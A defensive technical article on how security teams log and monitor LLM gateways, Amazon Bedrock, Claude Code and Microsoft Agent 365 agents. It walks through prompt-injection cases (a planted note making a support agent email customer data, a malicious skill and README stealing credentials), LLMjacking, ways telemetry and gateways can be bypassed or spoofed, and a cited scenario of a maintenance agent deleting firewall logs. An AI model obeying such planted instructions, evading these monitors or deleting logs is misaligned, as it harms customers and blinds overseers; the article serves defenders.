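LiteLLM and Bifrost use different log formats, so a company that runs both has the naming problem again. Splunk's add-on, TA LLM Gateway, converts both formats into a common one. According to Soto, the shared fields cover prompts, models, providers, tokens, cost, delay, tool calls, retries and failures. The add-on also labels errors, retries, requests with many tokens and use outside working hours, so a rule can search for these directly.

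Soto's lists of shared fields omit the caller, although he writes that useful logs should identify the user or agent, the service account and the application. A rule that counts requests per person may therefore need each gateway's own field for the key or user. Soto also wants logs to include the policy version the gateway applied and any approval or exception. LiteLLM's specification has fields for the filter's name and result, but none for a rule version or an approval.

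Soto demonstrates a search that displays suspected prompt injections next to the model's answers. He does not say how many attacks the search missed or how many harmless prompts it returned, and he cites no outside test of the add-on. Elastic customers, like Splunk customers, have a ready-made connection. Elastic's *LiteLLM Integration* collects LiteLLM's usage and cost records for Elastic's SIEM.

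### Snowflake's gateway traces

Snowflake, a cloud data company, offers Cortex AI Gateway in public preview. The gateway writes OpenTelemetry spans instead of using its own log format. According to Snowflake, it writes one span for each model call to a table that customers can search with SQL. The span records the authenticated user, the model, the tokens and whether the call succeeded.

The gateway can also forward MCP tool calls, and it records the tool, the identity that made the call and a status such as completed, error or denied by policy. If the retailer connected its mail tool this way, the refused email would have its own span. The span's status might only be "error", though, because the retailer's policy engine is behind the tool server and the gateway would receive only the reply.

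The gateway adds its spans beneath those of an application that already produces traces. It also produces spans for a script with no instrumentation, but an investigator would not see what the script did between model calls.

Snowflake argues that its figures are more reliable than a client's own report because the gateway counts the tokens itself. That is a fair point about token counts, but its sample query for finding unapproved AI use groups calls by the `User-Agent` header, which the client writes. A thief with a stolen access token could copy the header of a popular coding agent to make the calls look like a developer's. The authenticated user is a safer field for a security rule.

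Snowflake has separate settings for telemetry and for the text of prompts and answers. Turning off text collection leaves previously collected text readable, so a company that finds customer data in its traces still has to deal with that data.

### Detections that gateway data permits

A stolen virtual key is one of the easier things to detect. The detection rule needs the key's hash, the source address, the model and the time. Requests using the support agent's key should come only from the runtime's server, so a single request from any other address deserves an alert. A developer's laptop changes address too often for that check alone, so the SOC would have to add another condition, such as a request for a model the developer has never used.

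A SOC can also look for requests that reached the model unchecked. In LiteLLM's log, these have a `guardrail_status` of `guardrail_failed_to_respond` or `not_run` and an `llm_api_status` of `success`. A filter that crashes during an attack or an application that was never given a filter would leave this pattern, so the SOC first needs a list of the applications that should have one.

Levine and colleagues describe a rule that fires when a filter flags a prompt as attempted data theft and a tool returns sensitive data in the same session. They limited it to credentials and certain kinds of personal data, because an email address in a tool's output is often routine. Datadog built the rule on traces from its own security product. To reproduce it with LiteLLM, a SOC would need the filter's result, the tool's output and a session ID, which LiteLLM fills in only if the operator enables a setting.

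A match still does not prove that data left the company, so a responder has to find a later event that exposed the data or sent it out. The rule would probably have missed the refused email, since the filter passed the prompt and the email function returned only a refusal. Levine and colleagues give no alert counts or false alarm rates.

### What a gateway misses

Gateways record only the traffic that applications send through them. Levine and colleagues found agents and other LLM applications inside Datadog that sent requests directly to providers such as OpenAI. Datadog sells the tool that found them, so it benefits from reporting the problem, but the report is more credible than a warning about other companies would be because it concerns applications belonging to Datadog's own staff.

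A gateway can be easy to bypass. Snowflake's instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set the gateway's address in an environment variable on the developer's own machine. A developer with a personal Anthropic account could remove the variable and keep using Claude Code without the gateway. Snowflake's claim that no client can opt out is true only of clients that already use the gateway.

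To find traffic that bypasses the gateway, a SOC can search firewall logs for connections to model providers from any other machine. It can also compare the gateway's token counts with the providers' bills. Snowflake made a similar comparison early in its own use of AI and could not account for nearly 50% of the spending, which it calls "dark spend". The figure does not measure bypassing alone, because Snowflake was struggling to tie costs to individual engineers, and a shared key would also cause that problem.

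Some attacks finish before the gateway receives anything. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill, a package of instructions and commands that extends Claude Code. Datadog's researchers found it in circulation and reproduced it in a controlled test. While Claude Code was still preparing the prompt, the skill ran a command that printed the user's GitHub token and sent it to the attacker. The model then refused to run the skill. A gateway would have recorded that refusal, which would have looked like a failed attack even though the attacker already had the token.

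Tool calls leave a similar gap. In the support example, the model's request for `send_email` passes through the gateway, but the runtime sends the call itself directly to the tool server, so `mcp_tool_call_metadata` is empty. Even when tool traffic passes through LiteLLM, the field for the tool's result is optional, and the operator has to add custom code to fill it. Whether such a record proves that the action took place is a separate question for the tool server's own log.

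The gateway's log may also not identify the person behind a request. Every employee who uses the support agent shares its virtual key and server address, so the two entries identify only the application. The application can send an employee's ID with each request, which LiteLLM stores as `end_user`, but the gateway can't check this value, so a faulty or compromised application could supply the wrong ID. Personal keys don't fully solve the problem, because when an agent uses an engineer's key, its requests are logged under the engineer's name.

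### Amazon Bedrock's two logs

A company that rents models from a cloud provider can also use the provider's logs. Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), splits the information between an audit log and a content log.

CloudTrail is the audit log across AWS services. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that each log entry shows whether a request came from a user, a temporary role or another AWS service. For a model call, the entry also gives the time, source address, region and model, but not the prompt or the answer.

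Bedrock's invocation log records the full request and response, along with the caller's identity, the model and the token counts. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this log is off by default, and each configuration covers one account in one region. Bedrock stores any text over 100 KB in a separate file and puts a reference in the log entry, so a SIEM that imports only the entries will lack the longest prompts.

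Bedrock's coverage also depends on which endpoint (web address) an application calls. CloudTrail records model calls to the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint by default and at no extra charge. Another endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI and Anthropic. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes model calls there as data events, which customers must switch on and pay for. The invocation log does not cover `bedrock-mantle`. With default settings, CloudTrail would record an intruder listing the models there, but neither log would show the intruder using one. Even with data events switched on, the customer gets no prompts or answers. Existing detection rules that filter on the old source name will also skip `bedrock-mantle` entries, which have a different one.

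If the retailer's gateway forwards requests to Bedrock, both AWS logs show the gateway's role as the caller for every request. Identifying the application or employee behind a request requires the gateway's own log entry. The gateway could attach these details as request metadata, which the invocation log keeps, but AWS records whatever the caller supplies.

### Theft of model access

Stolen cloud credentials let a thief run models at the victim's expense or sell the access to others. The cloud security company Sysdig described the practice in May 2024 and called it LLMjacking. The attackers had a script that checked stolen credentials for ten AI services and looked up logging settings where it could. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that the practice could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day.

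On its security blog, AWS reconstructs one such theft from CloudTrail. An attacker used a flaw in a web application to obtain temporary credentials for the server's role, `webdev`. At 15:53:49 the attacker tried to create a user called `adm1n`, but AWS denied the request. Six minutes later, a console sign-in without a second authentication factor succeeded. At 17:20:00 the attacker listed the available models in a different region, and at 17:25:48 sent a prompt to Amazon's Nova Pro model. The entry for that call shows 944 input tokens and 126 output tokens.

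CloudTrail was enough to connect these steps because the same role appeared in all of them, but it could not show what the attacker asked. AWS tells responders to look for the prompt in the invocation log and, if logging was off, to note that the content is unrecoverable. That content could determine whether the victim has a legal duty to notify anyone, because 944 tokens could hold a page of customer records or nothing sensitive.

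The useful log depends on what the thief stole. The table assumes a retailer whose gateway forwards requests to the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint.

| Log | Thief uses a stolen AWS credential | Thief uses a stolen virtual key |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Nothing | The key, the thief's address, the model, the tokens and any captured text |
| CloudTrail | The stolen identity, the thief's address, the model and other actions in AWS | The gateway's role and address, as for any normal request |
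| Invocation log, if on | The stolen identity, the prompts and the answers | The gateway's role, the prompts and the answers |

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* is a detection rule for the left-hand case. It fires when someone uses a long-term user key to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. The rule targets long-term keys because most legitimate applications use roles with short-lived credentials. The attacker in AWS's reconstruction took less than six minutes between these steps, but the rule would not have fired because `webdev` was a role with temporary credentials.

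Other reported thefts fit the rule better. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* describes a case from FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet. The attacker used a long-term administrator key to create a new identity, subscribed it to models on AWS's marketplace and started calling them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 13 June the security company Darktrace detected failed attempts to list and call Bedrock models with a long-term key. The commands came from an address in Vietnam, while the account's earlier activity had mostly come from Amazon addresses.

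Another Elastic rule, *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, detects tampering with the invocation log. It needs only the service name, the action and its outcome, but it also fires on planned changes until the SOC exempts them. It won't fire if an attacker finds logging already off and leaves the setting unchanged. In a Sysdig case that Techzine reported in February 2026, the attacker checked whether model logging was active before calling several models. A SOC could add an alert for when an unfamiliar identity reads this setting.

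### The gateway as a target

A gateway stores provider keys for many applications and, if content capture is on, their prompts too. LiteLLM's published software was compromised twice in 2026. In March, attackers released malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean replacement on 30 March. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock later linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

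*Contained*, LiteLLM's own notice (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), describes the later attack, in which somebody took over the project's release process on 21 October and published version 1.107.0 with malware that stole credentials. The bad version was available for less than three hours. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads from the Python package repository, which is not a count of affected companies.

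LiteLLM's explanation changed as it investigated. Help Net Security quotes its early belief that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM deployment. Two days after the attack, LiteLLM published a root-cause analysis. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, staff had put a master key in a public repository in May and never revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used this key to enter an experimental agent platform and extract a GitHub token with owner-level access. This later account, which does not involve the logs, is probably more reliable.

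The early explanation still pointed to a real weakness in content capture. LiteLLM had observed Claude Code placing a user's GitHub token in a response body, and a gateway that logs responses would store that token. These logs can help a SOC reconstruct an attack, but an attacker who obtains them could use any credentials they contain, so the logs also need protection.

The victims' gateway logs would contain little evidence of the October theft. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if LiteLLM did not, and queried the gateway's database for stored provider credentials without sending a model request. Investigators at LiteLLM were also missing evidence, because the attacker had used an engineer's account to delete records of the release process. According to The Vanguard USA, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials for access to models within about four and a half hours. CloudTrail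 was the log most likely to record these tests, which took place in the victims' AWS accounts.

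## Coding agents on staff computers: Elastic's monitoring of Claude Code and Cowork

A coding agent opens files and runs commands on a developer's computer, but a gateway logs only the parts of that work that reach the model. For the rest, a SOC needs records from the agent's program. Elastic sells a SIEM and its engineers use Claude Code, so its security team built a pipeline that sends Claude Code's records to Elastic's product. Niemi (2026) explains the set-up and publishes the configuration files in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*. The post gives no counts of attacks found or false alarms and cites no outside test.

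The pipeline also covers Claude Cowork, part of Anthropic's desktop app. Cowork can read files, run code in a sandbox (an environment closed off from the rest of the computer) and use services such as Slack, GitHub and Google Calendar through MCP.

### Five events and the fields that join them

Both products send OpenTelemetry events, and Niemi lists five types.

| Event | When the program writes it | Main fields |
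|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | A prompt enters the session | Length; text if enabled |
| `api_request` | The model answers a request | Model, tokens, estimated cost, duration |
| `api_error` | A request to the model fails | Error message, status code |
| `tool_decision` | A person, a script or a setting allows or refuses a tool call | Tool, decision, source of the decision |
| `tool_result` | An allowed tool call finishes | Tool, success or failure, duration; arguments if enabled |

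A refused tool call produces a `tool_decision` event but no `tool_result`. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for Claude Code, lists many other events, including one for each connection to an MCP server. Another records changes of permission mode, so a SOC could see when a developer turned off all approval prompts.

Each event normally includes the user's email address and organisation ID. It also has a session ID, a prompt ID shared by all events that followed from the same prompt, and a sequence number. In Claude Code, a decision and its result also share a tool use ID, so an analyst can match them exactly.

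Niemi describes the sequence number as a counter that rises throughout a session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code restarts the count whenever the program starts, but a resumed session keeps its old session ID. Sorting a resumed session by sequence number alone could therefore put later commands before earlier ones. Anthropic recommends sorting by time and using the sequence number only to order events with the same timestamp.

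The identity fields can also be misleading or incomplete. Claude Code normally works under the developer's own account, so its events attribute every command to the developer, whoever wrote the instruction behind it. A `user_prompt` event doesn't prove that the developer typed anything, because Claude Code also writes one for turns it starts itself. If a company reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock or a plain API key, the events have no email address, only a session ID and a random installation ID, which changes if somebody deletes the file that stores it. The company has to add the developer's name through its own settings.

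### From the laptop to the SIEM

Administrators use the company's existing device management software to send every computer a managed settings file. The file turns on Claude Code's telemetry and contains the address of a collector and a token for logging in to it. Claude Code then sends its events to the collector, every five seconds by default.

Elastic's collector is its own version of the OpenTelemetry Collector. It checks the token, reads the name of the program that sent the event and adds a label for Claude Code or Cowork. It then writes the event to Elasticsearch, the database behind Elastic's SIEM. Customers of Elastic's cloud service can send events there directly.

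The events need processing before a SOC can search them properly. By default, Elasticsearch treats the values as plain labels, so an analyst can filter by cost but can't add costs up. The tool arguments arrive as one long string. Elastic's team changed the field types and added a step that splits the string, so an analyst can search for a particular MCP server or shell command.

The label determines which of these rules apply to an event. Niemi's collector configuration matches the names `claude-code` and `cowork`, but Claude Code sessions in the desktop app's Code tab now use `claude-code-desktop`. Unless Elastic has updated the configuration, events from those sessions would go to a general store without the team's field types. A search of the Claude Code store would omit them and show no error.

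Some databases may also discard the prompt text. Claude Code sends it in a field called `prompt`, but these databases treat the dot in `prompt.id` as meaning that `prompt` is an object containing `id`, so the two fields conflict. Since version 2.1.287, Claude Code has also sent the text as `prompt_text`.

Developers may be able to stop or redirect the export. According to Elastic's *Claude Code*, the documentation for a ready-made connection that was still in preview in July 2026, managed settings prevent this. But according to Anthropic's reference, a developer, or even a settings file inside a downloaded repository, can switch off event export unless the managed settings set that option, as they do in Niemi's example. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could also redirect one type of data to another collector. The sample event in Elastic's documentation comes from an earlier version, 2.1.175.

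The export can also fail by accident. Some companies use a script to produce the collector's login details, and if the script breaks, the SIEM receives nothing from that session until the script works again. A SOC could look for computers where EDR has recorded Claude Code running but the SIEM has no events from it.

### What the defaults leave out

Claude Code exports no telemetry until someone turns it on, and by default the export omits prompts and tool arguments. Elastic's team includes them by enabling two more settings, `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` and `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`.

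Cowork's telemetry defaults have changed. Administrators set its collector centrally, in Anthropic's admin settings. In April, Niemi wrote that Cowork included prompts and tool details automatically. According to Anthropic's Cowork reference from November, current versions send only metadata unless the company sets `otlpContentCapture` on each device. Some older versions still send prompts and tool details by default. A company that followed Elastic's instructions in April could therefore have lost that content after an update, even though events kept arriving.

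According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone send only metadata, not text, whatever the device setting. This metadata is still sensitive because it includes email addresses, the paths of connected folders and API error messages, which sometimes repeat part of a request.

Suppose a developer at the retailer downloads a repository and asks Claude Code to get it running. The times and values below are invented, but the fields follow Anthropic's reference. All eight events share a session ID and a prompt ID.

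| Time | Event | Recorded by default | Added by the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | `user_prompt` | 40 characters | "Get this repository running on my laptop" |
| 14:02:14 | `api_request` | `model-a`, $0.03 | Nothing |
| 14:02:14 | `tool_decision` | `Read`, accepted, source `config` | Nothing |
| 14:02:15 | `tool_result` | `Read`, success, 6,210 bytes | The path of `README.md` |
| 14:02:19 | `api_request` | `model-a`, $0.03 | Nothing |
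| 14:02:26 | `tool_decision` | `Bash`, accepted, source `user_temporary` | `./scripts/setup.sh` |
| 14:02:33 | `tool_result` | `Bash`, success, 7 seconds | `./scripts/setup.sh` |
| 14:02:37 | `api_request` | `model-a`, $0.04 | Nothing |

With both settings on, an analyst can see that Claude Code read the README and then ran a setup script, and that the developer approved the script once. With the defaults, the same events show only a short prompt, a file and a successful shell command, so the analyst cannot tell whether the command ran a routine test or stole a password. The defaults remove even more detail from MCP calls, recording the name of any tool from a user-added server as `mcp_tool`.

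Neither setting adds the README's text. If the README contained a planted instruction to run the script, Elastic's configuration would record only the path, and an investigator would have to recover that version of the file from the repository. A company could instead turn on `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, which records the full conversation with the model, including the results of tool calls. By default, Claude Code cuts off each logged API body at 60 KB, so a company that wants complete copies has to save them as files and collect the files separately. Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking from the copies under every setting.

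### The same minute in the EDR log

Suppose also that `setup.sh` is malicious. It installs some packages, prints the developer's AWS credentials and sends them to an outside server. EDR on the laptop might record these processes:

```
claude
└─ bash ./scripts/setup.sh
   ├─ npm install
   ├─ cat /home/dev/.aws/credentials
   └─ curl (connection to an outside server)
```

Claude Code's record of the command ends with "success" because the script ran without an error. The last two processes appear only in the EDR log, which does not show the developer's request or the approval.

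| Question | Claude Code's events | EDR |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer ask for? | The prompt, if enabled | No record |
| Did anyone approve the command? | The source of the decision | No record |
| Which command ran? | The command, if enabled | The process and its command line |
| What did the script start? | No record | The child processes |
| Where did the data go? | Only an address written in the command itself | The network connection |
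| What text led the model to run the script? | Not with Elastic's settings | No record |

Niemi recommends joining the two sources by time and computer, and describes one as the agent's intent and the other as its impact. "Impact" is a fair description, but the developer's prompt shows only what the developer wanted. The agent may have decided to run `setup.sh` because of the README, which neither source contains.

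Joining the records is also harder than the post suggests. Anthropic's list of fields describing a computer includes the operating system and processor type but not the computer's name, which is also missing from Elastic's sample event. A company could add the name through managed settings, or look up which laptop belongs to the email address. If a developer has two sessions open, both may run a shell command in the same second, and an analyst would need the command text to tell them apart, which is another reason to enable tool details.

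Claude Code can also produce traces, a feature still in beta. With tracing on, every shell command receives the trace ID in an environment variable, so a company's own build tools can add their spans to the same trace, though a malicious script has no reason to. Claude Code also sends the trace ID in a header with requests to Anthropic's model service. By default, it omits the header when a company routes requests through its own gateway, because some proxies reject unfamiliar headers. The company has to turn the header on if it wants the gateway's records in the trace.

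### Why neither record is enough alone

The approval records don't always show why a command was allowed. The source `user_temporary` in the example means that the developer chose "Yes" at a prompt. The source `config` covers company policy, the developer's own saved rules, the current permission mode and tools that Claude Code considers safe, and the event doesn't show which one applied. In an ordinary terminal session, a developer who chooses "don't ask again" produces one `user_permanent` event, and every later command that matches the saved rule has the source `config`. A SOC that counts only `user_permanent` events would see when the developer saved a risky rule but miss the commands it later allowed.

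Claude Code can also run commands through hooks, without a tool call. A hook is a command that the user or a plugin sets to run at a fixed point, such as before each file edit. Claude Code logs that the hooks ran and how many failed, but it includes their commands only when more detailed tracing is turned on. EDR should record the processes in either case.

EDR on a developer's laptop also has gaps. If Claude Code calls an MCP server on another computer, EDR may record only an encrypted connection. Cowork can run code inside a virtual machine, which EDR may treat as a single program. Claude Code sessions in the cloud don't run on the laptop, so the laptop's EDR can record only the developer's connection to the service.

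A second record is useful mainly because Claude Code and its telemetry run on a computer that an attacker may control. Malware with the developer's permissions could try to stop Claude Code or block its connection to the collector. If it can read the collector's token from the settings file, it could also send false events under the developer's name. An attacker can disable EDR too, but EDR usually has stronger protection against tampering, and a second product from a different company gives the attacker another system to defeat. The same danger can arise without malware, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of a maintenance agent that deletes firewall logs.

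Companies can also use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve logs from Anthropic's servers, which a change on the laptop can't erase. Niemi calls these logs the only source for logins, permission changes and use of Claude on the web. Elastic suggests putting them in the same timeline as the agent's telemetry, so that an analyst who finds a newly connected MCP server can check what the agent then did with it. According to Anthropic's help article, the API also covers Cowork and Claude Code sessions. A SOC would still need EDR for commands that a script starts by itself.

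### Agent Beacon and the lack of shared detection rules

Anthropic leaves detection to the customer's SIEM. Anthropic's reference matches security questions to events, such as `tool_decision` for blocked tool calls, but supplies no alerts. Niemi says Elastic's team is still working on detection.

Elastic's documentation includes a few starter searches. One looks for shell commands in the field `claude_code.tool_name`, but the sample event on the same page stores Claude Code's fields under `claude_code.events`, so the search may return nothing until somebody corrects the field name.

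Searches like these work for Claude Code and, with some changes, for Cowork. BlinkOps, which sells security automation, says that another company's tests found the same event types in both products, so one set of rules could cover them. A company whose developers also use Cursor or OpenAI's Codex CLI must handle more formats.

Agent Beacon, an open-source program from Asymptote Labs, converts records from several coding agents into one format. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon*, the program finds the supported agents on a computer and configures each one. Claude Code and Codex CLI send OpenTelemetry data to a collector on the same machine. Cursor needs hooks, which produce events for prompts, commands, approvals and file edits where Cursor makes the details available. Beacon writes everything to a single log and can forward it to a SIEM.

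Unlike Claude Code, Beacon records full telemetry by default, though the company can choose a mode that removes or shortens the text. A SOC is therefore more likely to have the commands it needs during an investigation, but the log on each laptop may contain more secrets. Beacon doesn't monitor processes or collect shell history, so it would not replace EDR in the setup script example.

Justin D'Souza, chief executive of Asymptote Labs, told Help Net Security that EDR products miss what an agent is trying to do and what context it uses. He also said the industry has no standard for writing rules that detect suspicious agent activity, which he blamed on the lack of a common format for recording that activity. Beacon is his company's attempt at such a format, so he benefits if customers accept this argument. The article reports early users but no independent test of Beacon.

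The problem he describes is real, but his claim that no common format exists is too strong. OpenTelemetry's conventions already name many of the fields, though agents follow them unevenly. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, notes that Claude Code uses the standard names for the conversation, the model and the tool call in its traces. However, Claude Code uses its own span names and omits the agent's name. A rule that matches `execute_tool` spans would therefore miss Claude Code's commands until the company's collector renamed the spans.

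### Traces from the Claude Platform

Companies also build agents on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. In October 2026 Anthropic added trace export to the platform as a public beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that the export covers direct requests to the models, Anthropic's Managed Agents and its software libraries. Honeycomb says traces from the Claude API and Managed Agents already follow OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions, so a SOC shouldn't need to rename their fields.

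The export matters most for managed agents, because it could show individual model and tool calls that the customer's own trace may miss. These spans would still come from Anthropic, which runs the agents, and the customer can't install EDR on Anthropic's computers to check them. If a managed agent changed a customer's file, the customer would have to get independent evidence from the system that stores the file.

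## Agents inside one vendor's products: Microsoft Defender and Agent 365

A company that follows Elastic's method has to match Claude Code's events to EDR records by time and computer, because the two products share no identifier. Microsoft sells tools for building agents, the directory that holds their accounts, an EDR product and a SIEM, so it can use one identifier in all of them. In a November 2026 post for the security company Compass Security, Scalzi explains how to set this up. He doesn't report how many attacks the setup caught or how many false alarms it raised.

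Agent 365 keeps a register of a company's agents and receives their telemetry. It went on general sale on 1 May 2026, according to *Playbook 3.14-D*, a troubleshooting guide. Entra is Microsoft's directory, and Sentinel is its SIEM. Defender XDR collects events and alerts from Microsoft's security products, including its EDR software, and Purview keeps audit records.

### Which agents Defender covers

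Since 1 July 2026, most of Defender's agent monitoring has required an Agent 365 licence, which companies can add to an existing plan or get with the Microsoft 365 E7 package. Before then, other Defender licences covered agents from two Microsoft platforms, Copilot Studio and Foundry. The SOC also has to turn on Defender's "Security for AI" setting and the Microsoft 365 connector, which brings detailed records of agents' actions into Defender.

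| Kind of agent | What the company needs | What Defender provides |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agents, which staff build with little code | Agent 365 licence, connector, a Copilot Studio setting and help from a Power Platform administrator | Standard alerts and blocking, plus extra checks on tool calls before they run |
| Foundry agents, which developers build in Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Agent 365 licence and connector | Standard alerts and blocking, plus extra alerts |
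| Agent Builder agents, which staff create inside Microsoft 365 Copilot | Agent 365 licence and connector | Standard alerts and blocking |
| Outside agents built with the Agent 365 software kit | Agent 365 licence, connector and code that sends telemetry | Standard alerts and blocking |
| Local agents on staff computers | Defender's EDR and antivirus, a beta release and one or two protection settings | Inspection and blocking for a few products |

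Microsoft's guide to the July change is unclear about Copilot Studio. It lists real-time protection among the features that unlicensed companies lose, but according to a later passage, the existing protection continues unchanged. A company without the licence would have to test whether blocking still works.

For local agents, Defender normally collects data through hooks that the agent's maker provides. A second setting inspects network requests from agents that lack these hooks. Scalzi lists four supported products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. Appel notes in a guide to the feature that an existing Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licence is enough. He and Scalzi both advise trying it on only a few machines.

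Defender can find many more local agents than it can inspect. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) reports that an October expansion brought the number of agent types it can find to 60. A SOC could therefore know that an agent is on a laptop but have no record of its tool calls.

This system does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot, the assistants that Microsoft runs itself. Purview audits their activity, and a separate connector can copy the audit records to Sentinel.

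### The agent's identity

Microsoft gives each managed agent a separate identity, an Entra account called an Agent ID. Administrators create the account from a template called a blueprint. LevelBlue, which sells managed security services, introduces the system for administrators in *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365* and points out that every agent inherits the permissions of its blueprint. One excessive permission in a blueprint could therefore affect dozens of agents.

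Each Agent ID has owners, who handle technical administration, and sponsors, who are accountable for the agent within the business. An analyst can ask the owner technical questions and ask the sponsor whether the agent should have been sending email. Entra also gives each agent a risk score. Microsoft requires an Entra ID P2 licence for the risk reports while they are in preview.

The same identity links three consoles. An analyst can copy an agent's `EntraAgentID` value from Defender's inventory table, `AgentsInfo`, and paste it into the Entra admin centre to find the agent's sponsors, permissions and sign-ins. A registration record lists the agent in the Microsoft 365 admin centre.

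Microsoft's telemetry format also requires each agent run to include the directory ID of the employee who started it, whereas OpenTelemetry's AI conventions don't identify the employee. Agent 365 rejects telemetry if the agent's ID does not match the program that signed in. Microsoft lists no similar check on the employee's ID, so a compromised agent could probably report the wrong person's ID.

`UserKey` identifies the employee in the record of an agent run, but in the record of a tool call it identifies the agent's own user account, if it has one. A rule that counts actions by `UserKey` could therefore attribute a request to the employee and the resulting email to the agent.

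### Where the records go

| Information | Table or log |
|---|---|
| An agent's owners, instructions, tools and permissions | `AgentsInfo` |
| Agent runs, model calls and tool calls | `CloudAppEvents` |
| Matches with Agent 365's real-time protection rules | `BehaviorInfo` |
| Alerts | `AlertInfo` and Defender's incident queue |
| Agent sign-ins | Entra's sign-in logs |
| Activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Purview, and `CopilotActivity` in Sentinel |

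Prompts and answers are missing from the table because analysts could not search them in `CloudAppEvents`, according to Microsoft's field list of June 2026. They could not search tool arguments or results there either. Agent 365 collects all of this text, and Microsoft uses it in other Defender pages and may make it searchable later. Scalzi recommends also turning on "prompt evidence collection", which gives Defender excerpts of users' prompts. Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information from these excerpts.

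Some text may never arrive because Microsoft's software kit has an option, off by default, that removes the input messages from the record of an agent run.

Agent 365 accepts OpenTelemetry spans for only four operations: agent runs, tool executions, model calls and output messages. It drops spans with any other operation name, including OpenTelemetry's own `retrieval`. It would therefore drop the support agent's search for passages unless the developers recorded the search as a tool call. Microsoft's list of tool types includes "Knowledge Source" and "file_search", so the developers wouldn't need to invent a new type.

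### One investigation, from alert to containment

Suppose the retailer adds the Agent 365 kit to its support agent and registers the mail tool with Agent 365. Registration matters because Defender checks calls to registered tools at Microsoft's tool gateway, according to Trent's *Runtime Protection for Agents*. When the agent reads the planted note and tries to email the customer's file, Defender classifies the call as data theft and blocks it.

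The block works only if the retailer has created a rule for it. Trent describes a default rule that records suspicious actions but lets them finish, which gives the SOC a baseline before it starts blocking. Scalzi suggests a blocking rule for all agents with every protection on. Recording first, as Trent describes, is probably safer for the retailer, because a mistaken block could stop staff from answering customers and neither writer gives a false alarm rate.

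The blocked email may not produce an alert by itself. Since July, Agent 365's real-time rules have written "behaviours" to `BehaviorInfo` instead of raising alerts. The retailer's SOC therefore needs a custom detection that searches this table and raises an alert. Scalzi writes that a blocked tool call by a Copilot Studio agent still raises an alert automatically.

The analyst opens the alert and looks up the agent:

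```
AgentsInfo
| summarize arg_max(Timestamp, *) by AgentId
| where Name =~ "support-agent"
| project Name, Owners, Permissions, McpServers,
          EntraAgentID, ObservabilityID
```

`AgentsInfo` keeps several snapshots of each agent, and the second line selects the latest. The result lists the agent's owner, its permissions and the tool servers it can reach. Earlier snapshots might show whether somebody recently changed the agent's instructions.

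`ObservabilityID` is meant to connect the inventory with records of what each agent did, but the two tables don't always store it in the same form. KQL Search's *Hunt for AI Agent activity with Agent Info*, a query that Robbe Van den Daele published in July 2026, works around this. It extracts the identifier from `ObservabilityID` by pattern matching, or from another field if that one is empty, then extracts the matching identifier from `CloudAppEvents` and joins the two tables. The join keeps only rows that match, so if the extraction fails, the analyst gets the same empty result as for an inactive agent.

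The query returns up to a week of activity by the support agent. To isolate one employee's request, the analyst takes the conversation ID from the tool call at the time of the alert and searches for everything that shares it:

```
CloudAppEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(1d)
| extend d = parse_json(tostring(RawEventData))
| extend Conversation = coalesce(
    tostring(d.ConversationId),
    tostring(d.CopilotEventData.ConversationId))
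| where Conversation == "CONVERSATION-ID"
| project Timestamp, ActionType, d.UserKey,
          d.ToolName, d.ErrorMessage
| order by Timestamp asc
```

The analyst has to search two fields because Microsoft stores the conversation ID in one field for agent runs and tool calls and in another for model calls. If the runtime reported every step, the analyst should find an `InvokeAgent` row with the employee's ID, and rows for a model call, an attempted `send_email` and a second model call. If the runtime also reported the block as an error, the `send_email` row has an error message.

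These rows show who asked and what the agent tried to do, but they don't contain the outside address or the planted note. The analyst may be able to read both in the alert's evidence or in Defender's agent activity pages, but can't search every agent's prompts for the address. The retailer would need its vector store's log to find other requests that retrieved the note.

The analyst then uses `EntraAgentID` to check the agent's sign-ins in Entra. An unfamiliar sign-in could mean somebody has stolen the agent's credentials. If all the sign-ins came from the retailer's own server, the injected instruction is the more likely explanation.

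An Entra administrator can use the same identity to contain the agent by blocking it with a Conditional Access policy, which determines which accounts may sign in and under what conditions. Rencore's *Agent Identity*, documentation from a vendor of governance tools, describes a simpler switch that disables the agent's account and prevents all sign-ins. If an administrator instead blocks the agent in the register, the analyst can rerun the first query with `LifecycleStatus` added and check that the value has changed from "Active" to "Blocked".

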